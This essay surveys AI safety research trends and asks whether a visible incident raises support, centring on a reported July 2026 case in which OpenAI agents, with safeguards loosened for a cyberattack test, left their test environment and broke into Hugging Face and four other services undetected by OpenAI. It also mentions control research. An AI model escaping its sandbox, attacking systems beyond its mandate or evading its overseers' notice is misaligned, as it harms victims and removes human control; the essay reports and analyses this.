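Later work suggests treating the individual correlations with caution. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. One benchmark, R-Judge, has a model read records of what agents did and say which were unsafe. R-Judge results had a 0.76 correlation with a test of general knowledge when scored by F1, which combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its warnings are right. The correlation was only 0.16 when the results were scored by the share of harmless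 records the model correctly passes. Whether a benchmark appears to measure capability can therefore depend on how the same answers are scored.

A model can also get a fairly high F1 score without any judgment. About 52.7% of R-Judge's records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than that of five of the 21 real models. Wang and colleagues also found that a small sample can be misleading. Among their first seven models, a correlation of −0.64 suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. *Safetywashing* has a larger sample of 26 models, but they are now more than two years old.

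Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three traits explained most of the differences between the models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Because the benchmarks overlap so much, another benchmark paper adds to the count of safety research but may tell people little beyond what they could learn from existing tests.

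### What researchers gain by choosing safety

A young professor needs published papers, preferably ones that others cite, to get tenure. Doing safety research doesn't seem to be a handicap. ETO found that the average safety paper had 28 citations and the average AI paper had 16, though a few famous papers can raise an average.

The choice of safety topic may matter more. The conference count included 657 papers on interpretability but only nine on control, which is research on preventing harm even when a model is working against its users. Much safety research appears in reports and blog posts, which tenure committees probably give little weight. A professor who thinks control is more important may still have a good career reason to study interpretability.

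Companies can offer higher pay and more computing power than universities, and a reputation for safety can help them recruit. Fortune (2025), drawing on a report by the investment firm SignalFire, says Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have attracted some top engineers. It also credits the company's flexible hours and the freedom it gives researchers. But an engineer who joins because of safety may end up writing code for the next model, so this kind of hiring doesn't necessarily increase the number of people working on safety.

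Researchers who move to a company may publish less. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their publishing rules from about 2022. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff looked for anything unflattering, and said it affected which projects people were willing to take on. If this one person's account is right, counts of published papers understate the safety research done inside companies, and some useful projects never start.

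Computing costs limit what people outside AI companies can study. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the lab's service, which lets them retrain models that anyone can download. A university group could use the credits to test whether a model's safeguards survive retraining, but not to observe a frontier model's training, where the dangerous behavior that worries many researchers may first appear.

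Funders may also prefer projects with predictable results, but there is little direct evidence of this. The large number of papers on interpretability and robustness is consistent with such a preference, because researchers in these areas can promise a measurable result within a year or two. The $160 million grant to Resolution, whose plans depend on new mathematical theory, is a counterexample. One funder's preferences certainly matter a great deal, since the conference safety papers credit Coefficient Giving, under its old name, 120 times, and no other charitable funder more than ten times.

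### Headcounts when AI does some of the research

The conference count is an example of research that takes less human labor because of AI, since a language model sorted the papers. At five minutes per paper, a person would have needed about 4,650 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. A headcount of the project would include only the few people who wrote the instructions and checked the results.

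The ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers is no longer a fair measure of how effort is divided if AI helps one group more than the other. How much it helps depends partly on how much computing power each group gets. Suppose a company has 100 people on safety and 1,000 on capabilities. With AI's help, each safety researcher does the work of two people, and each capabilities researcher, who has far more chips, does the work of five. The headcount ratio is still 1 to 10, but the ratio of work done is 1 to 25.

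The gap could also narrow, because a company that assigned half its AI agents to safety could multiply its safety research without hiring anyone. This would work better for some tasks than others. Agents do best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody has a reliable automatic check for whether a very capable model is safe. Safety researchers might then spend most of their time judging the agents' work, and the number of people able to do that well would matter more than the total headcount.

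## Whether visible incidents raise support

AI safety research has grown for a decade without a disaster to prompt it. A visible accident might speed up that growth, as oil spills and reactor failures have sometimes sped up other safety work. A first chance to check this came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI changed its own practices within weeks. But polls show no clear jump in concern that can be attributed to the break-in alone, and by early December Congress had passed no law in response.

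### What the theories predict

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of worse harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. Such an event can create a temporary opportunity for reform, because politicians find it hard to defend doing nothing. Reform is more likely if an organized group already has a proposal ready. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, Congress took only 17 months to finish an oil pollution law that it had argued about for more than a decade.

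The economist Anthony Downs was less hopeful. His 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology* describes an "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts know about a problem but the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who feel confident that society can fix the problem. Next, they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and attention shifts to a newer issue. Public attention to the original problem ends up low, though agencies and programs created when it was high often survive.

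Downs thought this happens to problems that hurt only a minority, that come from something that benefits many people, and that aren't exciting enough to stay in the news. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well, since few Americans have suffered from a runaway agent and many use chatbots. It fits the third poorly, because AI companies keep making news.

Neither author wrote about AI, but their theories imply roughly the following.

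| | One month after an incident | One year after, if reform came in time | One year after, if attention faded first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | Concern and salience both rise | Salience has fallen, but voters still back the new rules | Salience has fallen, and so has support for costly rules |
| Budgets | Emergency money and promises | New money in the regular budget | Congress has delayed or cut the promised money |
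| Laws | Hearings and new bills | A law has passed, probably one drafted before the incident | Bills have stalled over their cost |

Polls can't distinguish well between the two theories, because both are consistent with salience falling within a year. Budgets and laws are a better test, but the results for the 2026 incident won't be available until July 2027.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had loosened their safeguards for the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model.

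| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | An agent leaves its test environment, and OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face's live systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent attacked it, without knowing whose |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| July 30 | News reports say the agent also got into four other public services |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its report on what went wrong |

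ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites sources who told Reuters that OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until Hugging Face, the victim, published its post. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that it apparently took several days for anyone to stop the models, which had access to the open internet during that time.

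Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI promised a technical report from a review with outside advisers, which its Safety and Security Committee would oversee. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions in the meantime (Fortune, 2026). *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the four other services, and *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) covers the final report.

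The break-in meets most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that a more capable agent could do much worse. But the direct damage was small compared with that of an oil spill or an earthquake, and it fell mainly on technology companies. The public also got the story in pieces over six weeks. On July 16 it looked like another cyberattack. Five days later came the frightening news that a leading AI company had lost control of its own models.

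### Polls before and after

Comparisons between different polls are nearly useless because wording affects the answers so much. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans thought in September that AI was having a negative impact on society. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that a majority thought it was bad. Ipsos conducted both polls. The gap of at least 11 points probably comes mostly from differences in the questions, and it is larger than nearly every change in the answers to questions that pollsters repeated during 2026.

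Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers barely changed between March and September. But a break-in at a platform for developers doesn't affect most people's daily lives. Someone could become much more afraid of runaway agents and still give the same answer about the AI they encounter daily, such as chatbots and customer service lines.

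Opinion on the pace of AI development is more relevant. From July 25 to 27, days after OpenAI's admission, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71% in a May poll from the same series, so there was no surge in concern after the admission. The eight-point fall is too large for sampling error alone to explain, but the two polls may have worded the question differently or offered different answer choices.

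The outcome may also have reassured some people. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judge a manager whose project escaped disaster only by luck about as favorably as one whose project went smoothly. A voter who heard that a company had stopped rogue agents after they broke in might conclude that the defenses work.

Since March, Reuters/Ipsos has asked about AI's effect on society. The share who called it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. With about 1,250 people in each poll, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 4 points, so the rise may be due to chance. The break-in happened before the August poll, so if opinion did change between the two polls, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 is a likelier cause.

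The same problem affects YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21. Its result doesn't necessarily conflict with Quinnipiac's flat result from a few days later, because the two pollsters asked about different things. In Britain, too, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links its poll to a week of warnings about AI rather than to the break-in two months earlier.

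### Other reasons for the rise in concern

Concern about AI has risen sharply before without an accident. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same question every year since 2021.

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |
| 2026 (June) | 52% |

The only large increase came after the release of ChatGPT, a popular product. Pew's latest survey ended two weeks before the break-in, so another survey in June 2027 would be a good test of whether the events of 2026 had a lasting effect.

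Opinion can also move quickly without a visible incident. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, about two points a month. If concern had been rising that fast in 2026, a six-point increase over the three months around the break-in would be no evidence that the break-in had any effect.

Much of the worry about jobs also came earlier. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). On a similar question, Gallup found a smaller increase, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. By June, half of Americans feared that someone in their household could lose a job to AI, according to London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. Data centers and the midterm campaign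 then kept AI in the news through the autumn.

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. An accident that was frightening in itself should have worried both groups. A three-year comparison shows little about one month, but the result suggests that people's politics affect how they interpret bad news about AI. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, as Ortutay and Sanders note, and conservatives may be following his lead.

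Support for regulation also had limited room to grow, since 75% of Americans already wanted more regulation of AI in a poll that ended on April 2 (YouGov, 2026). An incident could still have made AI a higher priority for voters. In a poll from just before the break-in, 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026).

The evidence of a jump in salience after July is weak. From August 21 to 24, a month after OpenAI's admission, Ipsos (2026) asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The economy got 22%. AI doesn't appear among the answers, and the "other" category totaled 7%, though some people worried about AI may have chosen "economy, unemployment, and jobs". Blue Rose Research's polling suggested that the salience of AI rose more in the week after Coxon's resignation than in the previous year,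 which included the break-in. Unless something else pushed salience down that year, one employee's posts raised it more than the break-in by a swarm of rogue agents did.

However, the break-in probably made Coxon's warning easier to believe, because it showed that OpenAI had already lost control of its models once. If so, comparing July polls with June polls leaves out part of the break-in's effect.

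### What changed because of it

The break-in's clearest effect was on OpenAI itself, which cited it as one of its reasons for pausing some training in August, so the evidence for this link doesn't depend on comparing polls.

Funding is harder to link to the incident. Coefficient Giving made unusually large commitments in August, the month after OpenAI's admission, but its AI grants were already growing fast. Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups OpenAI brought in, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation, according to Stan. That grant came before the incident and allowed a specialist group to help. Britain gave its AI Security Institute more money in October, but as part of a broader AI package.

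Claims Journal reported "fresh calls for curbs" on AI within days, but the main federal proposal, Obernolte and Trahan's draft, dates from June. If Congress passes a stronger version in 2027, this will fit Birkland's pattern, in which an event helps an existing proposal. But Democrats will have taken control of Congress by then, and they might have passed such a bill anyway. Better evidence of the incident's effect would be a provision that addresses what went wrong in July, such as a duty to tell the victim of a rogue agent within a day or two instead of ten.

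### Pandemic preparedness after Covid

Covid killed more than a million Americans, so if disasters reliably led to spending on prevention, this one should have. The United States has two long-running grant programs that help health departments and hospitals prepare for emergencies. Both grew out of the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed.

| Fiscal year | Grants to health departments | Grants for hospitals |
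|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | About $940 million | About $515 million |
| 2020 (set before Covid) | About $675 million | About $276 million |
| 2023 | About $735 million | About $305 million |

The early growth and later decline fit Downs's cycle well. By 2020 the grants to health departments were 28% lower than in the early 2000s, even before adjusting for inflation. After Covid they rose by 9% in three years, while prices rose by about 18%, so by 2023 the grants bought less than they had before the pandemic.

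In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a larger plan to spend about $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, and in 2022 it asked for more than $80 billion over five. Congress approved neither plan, though it had spent trillions on relief, which matches Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward relief and overlook preparedness. Congress did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, and emergency money during the pandemic paid for better vaccines and disease monitoring, so judging the response by the two grant programs alone understates it.

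AI differs from a pandemic in ways that could make reform easier or harder. A handful of companies build the most capable models, so a government knows whom to regulate. But those companies are rich and can lobby against new rules, while preparing for a pandemic threatens no comparable industry. Covid also caused years of hardship that left many people wanting to stop thinking about it, whereas a short AI accident might not exhaust the public.

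### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to reform within a year. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so they had proposals ready when the crisis made both leaders more willing to compromise.

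The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty didn't stop the arms race. The American stockpile grew from about 25,500 warheads in 1962 to about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet one from about 3,300 to roughly 40,000 by the mid-1980s. Meanwhile the public lost interest. Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) reports that 64% of Americans called nuclear war the nation's most urgent problem in 1959 and only 16% did in 1964. The treaty may have contributed by ending most of the visible explosions and the fallout that had frightened parents.

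An AI treaty would be harder to reach after a crisis than the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1963 a few governments owned all the nuclear weapons, and each could detect another's atmospheric tests from far away. Private companies build most advanced AI, and a foreign government can't easily tell what a data center is doing. Fear of fallout had also been building for years before the test ban, so the missile crisis was not its only cause.

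The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania is closer to the break-in. Part of a reactor core melted, but studies have found no clear effect on public health. Within nine months American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still inspects their plants. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they did this because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. AI companies have some of the same motive, which may be one reason OpenAI wants shared safety checks. But nuclear companies faced a federal regulator that could close their plants. OpenAI and Anthropic face no such regulator, so a company that refused to join an inspection scheme could keep training models.

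### Waiting for a worse accident

In all these cases, people survived to learn from what had happened. A government that plans to act after the first serious AI accident assumes that people will survive it and have time to respond.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and that there is a 60% chance of a smaller accident first, one bad enough to make Congress act. Writing the law and putting it into effect takes two years, and half the time the catastrophe comes less than two years after the accident. Waiting for an accident before legislating would then prevent at most 30% of such catastrophes, and fewer if the law didn't always work.

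A smaller accident also has to be noticed before it can raise support. OpenAI reportedly learned what its own agents had done only because Hugging Face caught them and published a post. A more capable agent might leave no evidence for its victim to find.
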